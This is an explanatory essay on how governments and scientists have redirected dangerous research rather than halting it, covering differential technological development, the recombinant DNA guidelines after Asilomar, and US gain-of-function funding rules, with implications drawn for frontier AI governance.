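# Redirecting Dangerous Research That Could Not Be Stopped: Historical Cases and What They Imply for Frontier AI

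## What does it mean to redirect research instead of stopping it?

Redirecting research means changing how it is done while letting it continue. Governments, funders or the scientists themselves may change the methods, the order of the work, where it is done, who does it or how openly the results are published. They usually do this with dual-use research, whose results can be used for good or harm. Since the late 1930s, people have tried to redirect work on nuclear fission, recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms), cryptography, dangerous pathogens and human embryos. They are now trying to redirect work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

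A halt is meant to end the work altogether. After the cloning of Dolly the sheep, for example, most countries banned human reproductive cloning. A moratorium is a temporary stop, usually to allow time to make rules. In 1974 molecular biologists put off some recombinant DNA experiments until they could discuss the hazards at the Asilomar conference the following year. The guidelines that followed were a redirection, since they let most of the experiments go ahead behind barriers suited to the risk. A government can also leave research alone. In the 1960s Soviet military censors saw no reason to keep Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar out of the open literature. American engineers translated his book and used it for the stealth bomber, as Anders Sandberg recounts in *Differential Technology Development*.

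The same rule can stop research at one laboratory but only redirect it across the field. The Dickey-Wicker amendment of 1996 barred US federal funding for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. Laboratories that depended on federal grants had to stop this research, but others continued it with money from private funders and some US states.

### The mechanisms

The means of steering run from legal compulsion to plain inducement.

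| Mechanism | How it steers | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Funding conditions | Grants go only to work that meets set terms | US rules on gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent new or stronger properties |
| Containment rules | Riskier experiments need stronger barriers, or organisms unable to live outside the laboratory | Recombinant DNA |
| Review boards | A committee must approve an experiment before it starts | Recombinant DNA |
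| Prepublication review | An authority sees a paper first and can ask for changes | Cryptography |
| Secrecy | Scientists or the state keep results from rivals | Nuclear fission |
| Export control | Sending goods, software or technical information abroad needs a licence | Encryption software |
| Technical standards | An official specification settles what most people build | The US Data Encryption Standard |
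| Agreed limits | Researchers accept a line that they will not cross | The 14-day limit on growing human embryos |
| Safer substitutes | A new method gives the same benefit with less danger | Reactor fuel that is harder to use in a bomb |
| Paying for other work | Grants draw specialists into civilian projects | Weapons scientists after the Cold War |

Many of these methods depend on a chokepoint, something the research needs and a few parties control, such as grant money or a material. They also depend on who does the work, since smugglers and hobbyists have less to lose than most researchers. Sandberg observes that restrictions affect research more than the technology itself, because most researchers work openly in organisations that try to obey the law, and want funding and prestige from the rest of society.

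### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The best-known theory of redirecting research is "differential technological development", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He reasoned that bans are weak because, in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, somebody will probably develop any feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least if it needs no rare materials or large factories. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single violation could be fatal if the banned technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild. People can still affect how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order, so that vaccines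 and diagnostics, for instance, come before new biological weapons.

Suppose a hazardous technology is due in year 10 and the defence against it in year 14, which leaves four years of exposure. Delaying the hazard by two years would still leave two years of exposure, and speeding up the defence by three would still leave one. With both changes, the defence would arrive in year 11, a year before the hazard.

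The plan can also easily fail. If a rival laboratory ignores the delay and finishes in year 10, there is again a year with the hazard but no defence. The same happens if the two lines of research share so much that delaying the hazard by two years also delays the defence by two years, to year 13. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares this second problem to technologies joined by elastic bands, so that pulling on one drags others along.

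Someone who asks for slower development may want technologies to arrive in a better order, more gradually, or simply later. *“Slower tech development” can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* draws this distinction. Only order matters in the example above, because delaying both dates by ten years would still leave a gap of four years.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents a formal model of how fast to scale up a technology of unknown danger. In the model, scaling up gradually gives a regulator time to learn whether the technology is harmful and gives a harmful technology time to become safe. The rate at which a harmful technology becomes safe is λ(l, t), where l is the scale of use and t is time. This rate never rises as l grows, on the assumption that harm is harder to mitigate once a technology is widely used.

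But delay can backfire. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents a model relevant to the 2026 proposals to pace AI. In the model, a rule that caps risk raises the probability of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points when safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the fitted case. Weak research forces a longer slowdown, and a smaller monthly risk over many more months can add up to a larger total. For example, a hypothetical 1 per cent monthly risk comes to about 11 per cent over a year, while half that monthly risk comes to more than 16 per cent over three years. The model's result can change sign depending on how hazards are scaled, so the 20.1-point figure is better read as a warning than as an estimate.

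Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, adapted Bostrom's principle for research funders and regulators. They sort the relevant technologies by what each does to a risk:

- Risk-increasing technologies cause harm, either insidiously or through their potential for catastrophe.
- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as electronic locks do for nuclear weapons.
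- Defensive technologies reduce the risk and leave its source as it was, as a vaccine does.
- Substitute technologies bring similar benefits with less risk.

Their model case is low-emission energy, which is also the best evidence that deliberate acceleration can work in peacetime. According to Sandberg, the price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 per cent with every doubling of the total shipped. Ten doublings at that rate cut the price to roughly a ninth of its starting level.

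Sandbrink and colleagues' principle is wider than redirection, because in some cases they would halt a risk-increasing technology outright. They present it as one approach among several, to use alongside broader governance. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), makes the same argument under a new name. The argument requires that somebody can foresee what a technology will do and that somebody can change its timing. The paper concludes that both are sometimes possible.

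Foresight looks like the harder of the two. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) points out that a missile shield that protects a country may also tempt it to strike first, and that an attacker could vaccinate its own side before releasing a disease. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early because it would help against the dangers of nanotechnology, but Nielsen suspects that few people would class it that way today. Sandberg argues that prediction is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology. Physicists could tell long before the first bomb that nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, while the Soviet censors had no such clue about radar.

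### Four tests of whether a mechanism worked

We can tell whether a mechanism changed the research or only existed on paper by asking whether people complied, whether the work moved elsewhere, whether the danger fell, and what would have happened without the mechanism.

Compliance is not guaranteed, even in an army. Electronic locks on American nuclear weapons became mandatory in the 1960s, but Sandberg reports that military resentment delayed their adoption for many years and that officers may have set the codes to all zeros.

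Displacement occurs when restricted work moves to another funder, country, company or secret programme. Work can also shift to a similar product. For example, a 1995 treaty protocol prohibits laser weapons designed to blind people, and interest in them seems low, but developers have since built weapons that dazzle people or blind equipment.

Drug prohibition shows why whether researchers obey a ban and whether the ban makes people safer should be tested separately. Scientists obeyed, and research on the banned substances shrank drastically. But production and use stayed widespread, and criminal chemists kept finding new compounds and new ways to make them.

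The danger of rare disasters is hard to measure. If a rule halved the yearly chance of a serious laboratory accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the probability of twenty years without an accident would rise only from about 82 per cent to 90 per cent, so a clean record would be very weak evidence that the rule had helped. Evidence on near misses, or on how many people handle the dangerous material, is often more informative.

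Skipping the last test exaggerates a mechanism's success more than skipping any other. A 1977 convention forbids hostile weather modification, and no army has a useful weather weapon. But cloud seeding in the Vietnam War was unreliable, and the technique might have come to nothing without a treaty. Sandberg likewise says the bans on reproductive cloning succeeded because hardly anyone wanted it.

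### Was the research really unstoppable?

Research that supposedly could not be stopped is often research that a government chose not to stop. A government with the power to cut off funding or prosecute may judge the benefits too large to give up, and it can still set conditions on the work. A government that lacks the power to end the work may be unable to redirect it either, because researchers who would ignore a ban can also ignore a containment rule.

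The general case for inevitability is Bostrom's technology completion conjecture. As Sandberg states it, unless research and development effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. One reason is the number of actors. If each of n laboratories independently has a probability p of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5 per cent, that chance is 40 per cent for ten laboratories and 92 per cent for fifty. Large benefits raise p, and knowledge that spreads easily raises n. None of the bans in Sandberg's survey was watertight.

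The formula assumes that laboratories decide independently, but they rarely do. They share funders, journals and reputations, and most steering mechanisms work through those ties.

Many possible technologies were also never built. In *Paths Untaken*, Matthijs Maas (2022) notes that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered, and that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment. Historians may undercount such cases because weapons that were never built get little attention. But Maas acknowledges that many of the candidates need more study and that some projects ended because they looked costly or unworkable. A few of the explanations also seem strained. For example, Maas attributes the early decline of the electric car partly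 to the masculine image of the petrol engine, when poor batteries would explain it at least as well.

The research group AI Impacts applies a stricter standard. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could expect substantial value from a technology and held back because of harm to others. The group includes geoengineering in its list of *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, with an estimated value of one to ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century. This is hard to reconcile with the view that someone will always pursue a technology if the incentive is large enough, although the incentive for geoengineering has not existed for very long.

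Nielsen disputes the premise about commercial potential. Public opposition made some kinds of nuclear technology so expensive to develop that hardly anyone did, which suggests that commercial potential depends partly on politics. He adds that an imperfect ban can still be worth having, just as a lock on a house is useful even if a determined burglar could get in.

Others object that believers in inevitability assume what they need to prove. Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, has argued that full automation is both inevitable and desirable. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, calls this total determinism and answers that societies have steered technology before. Mechanize's commercial interest does not make it wrong, but it is a reason to ask for evidence, especially as the belief can help make itself true. A laboratory that goes ahead because it is sure others will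 helps bring about the development it considers inevitable. The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen similarly argued that technology may not drive history, but that influential people's belief that it does has real consequences. *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) takes their point as its epigraph.

Steering research does not require settling whether every possible technology will eventually arrive. The completion conjecture concerns the very long run, and a policy may need to gain only a few years. Bostrom argues that even if every technology does arrive, it matters when each one does and what protection exists by then. But a little extra time does not help where defence is much harder than attack, or where attack keeps the advantage permanently.

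Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote of AI in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He called progress in AI inexorable, but thought people could change the order in which they build things, the uses they choose and the way they introduce them. He based the claim that progress is inexorable on a decade of working in the field, and his company sells AI. The essay's main proposal amounts to differential development: speeding up interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and using export controls on chips to gain a lead of one or two years over China. Democracies could use part of that lead to make interpretability work. Without it, Amodei expected geopolitical rivalry to make any slowdown "essentially impossible". On that account, whether AI development can be slowed depends on how close the competitors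 are, which governments have some influence over.

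## What did the recombinant DNA guidelines change in the laboratory?

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer in animals into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that when he lectured on the work at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, about eighty people sat up until midnight arguing about the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and phoned Berg to warn him that it was dangerous. According to Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Berg was annoyed and doubtful but asked his colleagues what they thought. In 1972 his group joined the viral and bacterial DNA but did not put the result into bacteria.

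Few laboratories could have copied Berg's method. But in June 1973, at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, Herbert Boyer described a far easier method that could join DNA from any two organisms. Attendees voted overwhelmingly to send a letter asking the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and by a smaller majority to publish it. The academy formed a committee chaired by Berg.

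In July 1974 the committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins. The other would join genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own chromosomes. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* relates that the committee asked only for care in work with DNA from animal cells. Grace notes that the committee kept the list short partly so that colleagues would accept it. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, to draw up guidelines, and it called for an international conference.

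About 150 scientists from 15 countries met at Asilomar, on the California coast, in February 1975, with journalists in the room. The organisers doubted that the meeting would agree on anything and hoped to avoid a vote. On the last night a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if an experiment harmed somebody. His talk frightened many listeners, and the next day the conference voted overwhelmingly for the organisers' recommendations. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, voted against them. NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met the day after the conference, and NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976.

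### How the guidelines worked

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) proposed matching the strength of containment as closely as possible to the estimated risk. Berg and colleagues said the first estimates would be intuitive and expected to revise them. Their four levels of risk became four levels of physical containment in the NIH guidelines. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, Talbot's account from inside NIH, describes them as follows.

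| Level | What the laboratory needed |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air flowing inward through the whole laboratory, as if it were one large hood |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through glove ports, with further barriers around them |

Even the lower levels required many researchers to change their habits. The Asilomar statement ruled out eating, drinking and smoking in the laboratory at the lowest level, and pipetting by mouth at the next. The field's rapid progress had attracted scientists from other disciplines who had never learned to handle microbes, and Grace reports that their methods shocked more experienced colleagues. Berg and the geneticist George Church both count the spread of physical precautions among the conference's most important results. Of all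 the changes in the laboratory, this one probably has the most certain benefit, because such precautions prevent ordinary infections whether or not recombinant DNA is dangerous.

Biological containment was a newer idea. Most experiments used K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For riskier work, researchers had to disable the strain further, for example by making it sensitive to sunlight and bile and dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature. They then had to give the NIH data on how well the strain survived, and the advisory committee had to approve the strain.

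Physical and biological barriers multiply each other's protection. If one bacterium in a thousand escapes the laboratory, and one in ten thousand of those survives outside, only one in ten million does both. A safer strain could therefore make up for a less elaborate laboratory. Under the Asilomar scheme, some work with animal viruses could move to a lower containment level once safer strains existed, which gave scientists a reason to develop them.

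With no record of accidents to go on, scientists used biological reasoning to sort the experiments by risk. Berg and colleagues asked for stricter containment of DNA from mammals, especially primates, than of DNA from cold-blooded animals, because mammalian DNA was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Once researchers had fully characterised a piece of such DNA, they could handle it under lighter rules. Berg and colleagues considered some experiments too dangerous for any existing laboratory, including work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, with toxin genes, and with more than ten litres of a culture able to make something harmful. The NIH guidelines also listed prohibited experiments.

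A biosafety committee at each university oversaw the work, and the national advisory committee dealt with the harder questions. The national committee began with 14 scientists and gained two lay members in 1976. In 1978 NIH enlarged it to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public health or the environment. From then on, every local committee also needed at least two members from outside the institution.

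The penalty for breaking the guidelines was the loss of grant money. From 23 June 1976, the guidelines applied to NIH's own laboratories and to its grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). The original version bound nobody else (Congressional Research Service, 1982), though the two other main federal funders, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Agriculture, soon adopted it. In 1977 a federal committee recommended a law to cover private industry. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA that year, but none reached the floor of either house.

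### Who followed the rules

Grace found that everyone observed the moratorium, even scientists who thought it unjustified, although no funder enforced it. Much of the testimony comes from Berg and David Baltimore, who organised the moratorium and had some reason to remember it favourably, but nobody seems to have identified a violation in open science. The moratorium was also more limited than its reputation suggests, covering a few kinds of experiment in a small field for about seven months.

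Compliance with the guidelines was high but imperfect. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid in their work on the insulin gene before NIH had certified it, and later destroyed the material. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with cells carrying recombinant DNA, without the required approvals. NIH withdrew some of his funding, and he resigned as head of his division. NIH could penalize Cline only because he depended on federal grants.

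Companies had no grants to lose, and many people expected them to ignore the guidelines. But Baltimore told Grace that everyone in industry obeyed every recommendation of the advisory committee. Grace concludes that companies followed the rules more rigorously than most universities, because they had strong incentives to comply and more money to spend on safety. In 1980 NIH added a voluntary procedure for companies to register experiments and have new strains certified.

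Business records show that companies were less enthusiastic about local rules, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), a history of biotechnology around Boston. Genentech settled in industrial South San Francisco partly because it feared public demands for regulation elsewhere. Cetus put its recombinant DNA laboratories in Emeryville, California, and stayed when the city passed its own rules, hoping nobody would enforce them. In 1982, a technician at Biogen's laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink.

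Cambridge, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had gone further than NIH. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory there, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, opened public hearings on the evening NIH announced its guidelines. The city council then suspended research while a board of citizens studied the danger. Talbot reports a six-month suspension of P3 and P4 work, while Scheffler reports a three-month suspension of all recombinant DNA work. The board included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil. According to Talbot, none of the members had known anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony.

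In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with additions such as health monitoring for laboratory workers. The council enacted these recommendations the next month. It also banned P4 work and created a city committee to supervise the universities' own committees.

Some research moved elsewhere. Baltimore complained to MIT that the city forbade experiments that NIH allowed. Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space at MIT, at Cold Spring Harbor in New York or further away until their own laboratory was ready. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and one of Biogen's founders, took important gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, the British biological warfare laboratory, because he feared the Cambridge rules would delay him. This displacement was fairly harmless, because most of the work went to places that also had containment rules.

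The companies later came back to Cambridge. When Biogen chose a site for its American laboratory in 1980, an executive preferred the city because "the battle […] has been fought" there, while neighbouring towns were still unpredictable. Cambridge had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and Biogen helped negotiate a new one. The company accepted inspections and fees but refused to have its permit reopened every year. Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried Somerville, which had no ordinance, and gave up after 200 residents came to question the plan.

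Scheffler concludes that stable local rules helped the industry grow, and by 2024 ninety communities around Boston had such rules. But Biogen's scientists insisted on being close to Harvard and MIT, so some companies would probably have come anyway. The evidence that strict rules did not drive the industry away is stronger than the evidence that they attracted it.

### Why NIH relaxed the rules

NIH made its first large cuts to the requirements after only thirty months. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. In December 1978 NIH lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted the least worrying ones. European bodies coordinated their own relaxation with NIH. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, the 1978 revision suggested that the burden of proof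 was shifting to those who wanted special precautions.

The 1978 version also made further changes easier. Anyone could propose a change. NIH published the proposal at least 30 days before an open meeting of the advisory committee, which discussed it and the public's comments, then voted. Between December 1978 and August 1982, NIH revised the guidelines about every three months, mostly to exempt more experiments or to lower the containment required for the rest.

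NIH did not publish its formal plan for experiments on the risks until 1979, so the first big relaxation seems to have depended mainly on expert judgement. That judgement has held up. Talbot reports that by 1983 thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant DNA clones, and no one had demonstrated a hazard. In 1995 Berg and Maxine Singer, another of the Asilomar organisers, wrote that most such experiments were unregulated and that good high schools taught them.

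### Would the barriers have held back a real hazard?

Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call the guidelines a remarkable success that led to human insulin, vaccines and pest-resistant crops. They also consider the fears of engineered microbes "greatly overstated". If so, an escaped bacterium would have done no harm, and the safety record is almost no evidence of whether the barriers would have contained a dangerous one.

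Grace considers how much the precautions would have helped if the danger had been real. In Grace's example, organisms escape about once a month and the new precautions halve that rate. If each escape gives people a brief stomach ache, the precautions remove half the harm. But if the first escape would destroy civilisation, they only delay the expected date from one month away to two.

To put off such a disaster for an expected fifty years, the precautions would have to cut escapes by a factor of 600. The Asilomar organisers hoped for improvements on this scale, mainly from the weakened bacteria, which they expected to make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. A thousandfold improvement would stretch one month to about 83 years. But Grace reports that the bacteria proved hardier than their designers thought. This matters little if an escaped organism would only cause a stomach ache,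 but most of the protection against a catastrophic one would have depended on these bacteria.

If scientists had learned that the research was more dangerous than they thought, they could perhaps have moved experiments to a higher level of containment or added to the list of forbidden experiments. They had no stronger containment for work already at the highest level. Grace doubts that they would have closed down a large part of the field on moderate evidence of danger, because many wanted to continue their experiments and a significant minority thought that nobody should ever restrict science.

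### What the organisers left off the agenda

The organisers excluded two subjects from Asilomar, biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) describes how Baltimore opened the meeting by calling recombinant DNA possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, then ruled that subject out of the discussion. One working group had written a statement calling for a treaty to ban engineered microbes for military use, but the organisers left it out of their draft. When participants objected, Berg offered a vaguer sentence about experiments that nobody should do with the containment then available, and the meeting adopted it.

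Critics saw this narrow agenda as a way of keeping control. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the Cambridge board, complained that the conference considered only experiments its participants wanted to do and ignored commercial and other uses. He also suggested that the organisers refused to publish a working group's dissent at length because visible disagreement might have encouraged outsiders to take over. Grace found that attendees as well as critics often name avoiding legislation as a major motive. The left-wing group Science for the People, which had no representative at Asilomar, sent an open letter demanding public participation. The organiser Sydney Brenner said that most of those present "just read and threw away" the letter.

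Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, argue that self-policing by biologists was only a small part of what made the research governable. They give more credit to the long public negotiations in Cambridge and in towns such as Ann Arbor, Princeton and Berkeley. Boyer and his collaborator Stanley Cohen had a different objection, and Cohen remembered the conference as a witch hunt where scientists were afraid to speak their minds.

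The organisers replied that they could not have reached agreement any other way. Baltimore said questions of value and politics would have obscured the technical discussion. Berg added that the participants had no control over germ warfare, and that the many journalists present kept the meeting from looking like a secret deal among scientists. Both thought the method works only for scientific questions, and that a similar process for stem cells failed because that dispute was about ethics. The organisers could also point out that NIH was able to loosen its guidelines every few months, which would have been much harder with an act of Congress.

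This explains why the scientists could agree, but it does not show that they were the right people to decide how much risk the public should bear. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that researchers tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were dangerous. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake. The Cambridge board provides a useful check on this bias because most of its members had nothing to gain from the research. They settled on rules close to the NIH's, with a few additions, which suggests that self-interest had not led the scientists to set the barriers absurdly low.

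The board had no authority over weapons, however, and this omission mattered more. In the 1970s the Soviet Union built up a large secret biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, which was founded in 1974 and posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Biopreparat eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on offensive weapons until the Soviet Union collapsed, although the country had joined the 1972 convention banning them. Cobb reports that the Soviet Union started FERMENT, a project to develop weapons with recombinant DNA, before the Asilomar conference, and that it later applied the technique successfully.

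Some accounts claim that Soviet scientists worked through the moratorium. The dates make this possible, but a government can start a programme long before its laboratories do any particular experiment. Proving the claim would require evidence that Soviet scientists carried out one of the deferred experiments between July 1974 and February 1975, which Cobb's account does not provide. It does show that "universal" compliance meant compliance among scientists who worked in the open. The moratorium depended on reputation and the guidelines depended on grants, neither of which had much influence over a secret military programme. Discussing weapons at Asilomar would probably not have stopped the programme either, since the treaty did not stop it.

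### The 2026 draft policy

Asilomar became a model for later meetings, including one at the same site in 2017 where AI researchers drew up a set of principles. A three-day summit in February 2025 marked the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting. Participants spent the next three months drafting 27 "entreaties", each supported by at least a tenth of attendees, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. The entreaties were less definite than the 1975 statement. Unlike the 1975 meeting, the summit had biological weapons on its agenda, and one entreaty condemns them.

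One working group also discussed Evo 2, an AI model that predicts and generates genetic sequences. Its developers had left the sequences of known human viruses out of its training data, but within a month of the model's publication a user had put them back and released the altered model. The designers of the weakened bacteria had faced a similar but less serious problem, since few people had any reason to make the bacteria hardier again.

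NIH now wants to replace the 1976 guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, contains a draft policy for all laboratory research with biohazards that may threaten human health, including natural pathogens and toxins. The draft is separate from the funding rules for the most dangerous pathogen experiments. It would no longer cover genetically modified plants, and it would let biosafety committees delegate review of some low-risk work to one or a few members.

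Under the draft, institutions would have to post every incident report on a public website, according to a comparison by NIH (2026). Today, people can get these reports through freedom of information requests. Institutions would also have to give NIH a written assurance of compliance every four years.

The policy is still a draft. The comment period ended on 19 October 2026, and Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of federal policy changes, still listed it as a draft after 26 October. It would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, so the old guidelines will apply well into 2027. The sanction would still be the withholding of grant money. An institution that takes any NIH money would have to follow the policy in all its research, whoever pays for it, but a company that takes none could still ignore it. NIH has asked the public how to persuade such laboratories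 to comply voluntarily.

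## Have funding rules changed gain-of-function research?

In the United States, experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous come under separate funding rules, which grew out of two studies of H5N1 bird flu. H5N1 seldom infects people and hardly ever spreads between them. But it killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it in the early 2000s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for people in flu research. The teams wanted to learn whether H5N1 could evolve naturally into a pandemic virus. Critics feared that the altered virus would escape or that somebody would copy it,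 and the fear of copying led to a dispute over publishing the papers.

Flu researchers voluntarily stopped gain-of-function research in January 2012. Like the recombinant DNA moratorium, the halt was meant to give time for discussion. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the researchers resumed the work a year later, and that in February 2013 the US government issued new rules for research with H5N1 and certain other pathogens and toxins.

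Laboratory accidents unrelated to gain-of-function work revived the argument in 2014. In June, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they thought they had killed. In July, researchers found forgotten vials of live smallpox virus in a cold room at the Food and Drug Administration. That October, the White House paused federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. SARS and MERS are coronavirus diseases that have killed roughly 10 and 35 per cent of known patients, respectively.

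The government has replaced or revised the rules four times since. Each version has relied on federal money.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who decides | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding pause, October 2014 | Work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful | NIH, under a White House instruction | No federal money for the work |
| Review framework, 2017 | A proposal "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | The funding agency, after advice from a departmental panel | Refusal of the grant, or extra conditions |
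| Oversight policy, May 2024 | Certain experiments with listed agents, or work that enhances a pathogen with pandemic potential | The institution and the funding agency, with the agency's department for the riskier category | Loss of eligibility for federal funds |
| Executive order, May 2025 | A project that might be "dangerous gain-of-function research" | NIH, under White House guidance | Suspension in the United States, termination in some foreign countries |
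| Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research, July 2026 | Any of seven outcomes that could seriously harm society | The funding agency, after advice from an independent body | Loss of current grants and up to five years without new ones |

### Four referrals in eight years

*Public Health Preparedness* (2023), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the 2014 pause covered 21 projects, some of which NIH later exempted. During the pause, a federal advisory board studied the risks and concluded in 2016 that only a small part of gain-of-function research was dangerous enough to need extra review. The board also recommended overseeing such research regardless of who funded it, but the government has still not done so.

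The Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, ended the pause in December 2017 with a review framework. The framework covered pathogens that someone had made more transmissible or more virulent, and that were likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. It left out natural pathogens, disease surveillance and vaccine production. Funding agencies had to refer any proposal they thought met the definition to a panel in the health department. The panel applied eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks, whether the laboratory could work safely, and whether a less dangerous method could answer the same question as well. The panel could only advise, because the National Security Council had determined that only the funding agency could award or refuse a grant.

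By September 2022 the panel had reviewed three proposals, all on influenza. Two were bird flu projects that the 2014 pause had interrupted. NIH let them continue with added conditions, such as more frequent reporting. The panel also found the third acceptable with further safeguards, but NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen. This is the clearest example of redirection under these rules, since the scientists kept their grant but gave up the dangerous method.

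GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that NIH had referred four projects by July 2025. Researchers had modified three of them or removed parts to make them acceptable, and the fourth received no funding. The 2023 audit described the changes to the first two projects as new grant conditions, so some of the modifications may have been very minor.

Four is a small number compared with the 200 to 300 proposals and projects that NIH told GAO it supported each year involving agents on the government's dual-use list. Most of that work would not have made a pathogen more dangerous, so the panel should not be expected to have seen all of it. But GAO found that the trigger for review was unclear. One expert told GAO that "reasonably anticipated" could mean more likely than not, while others might take it to mean certain. NIH officials considered the wording adequate, but the NIH institute that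 funds most of this research had written its own guidance telling staff to refer doubtful cases.

The framework may also have changed more research than the count of four referrals includes. The same institute let applicants avoid departmental review by changing the work or removing the risky part. The count leaves out any experiments that scientists dropped as soon as a programme officer raised a question. According to the Congressional Research Service, the health department did not publish how many projects researchers withdrew after it received them.

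A dispute over bat coronaviruses showed how much depended on the definition. The non-profit EcoHealth Alliance had an NIH grant to study the risk that these viruses would spread to people, and some of the experiments took place at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Researchers there combined parts of different coronaviruses to make viruses that could infect human cells. NIH did not refer the grant to the panel. It reasoned that the bat viruses were not potential pandemic pathogens, because they had not been shown to infect people, and that nobody expected the experiments to make them more dangerous. Critics said the rules were meant for exactly this kind of work. Defenders answered that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not enhanced it.

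### A policy that arrived too late

The 2024 policy would have settled part of this argument. It covered any experiment that produced a more dangerous pathogen with pandemic potential, whatever organism the researchers started from. It also lowered the severity threshold from serious illness or death to moderate disease, and counted experiments that help a pathogen evade existing immunity. Researchers would have had to identify such work themselves and report it. The Dispatch reported that scientists who broke the rules could lose eligibility for federal funds and that their institutions could lose funding for all life sciences research.

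Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* noted that the policy was narrower than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's rules as too weak, gave the policy an A minus. He thought it was much clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would learn so little about the projects under review.

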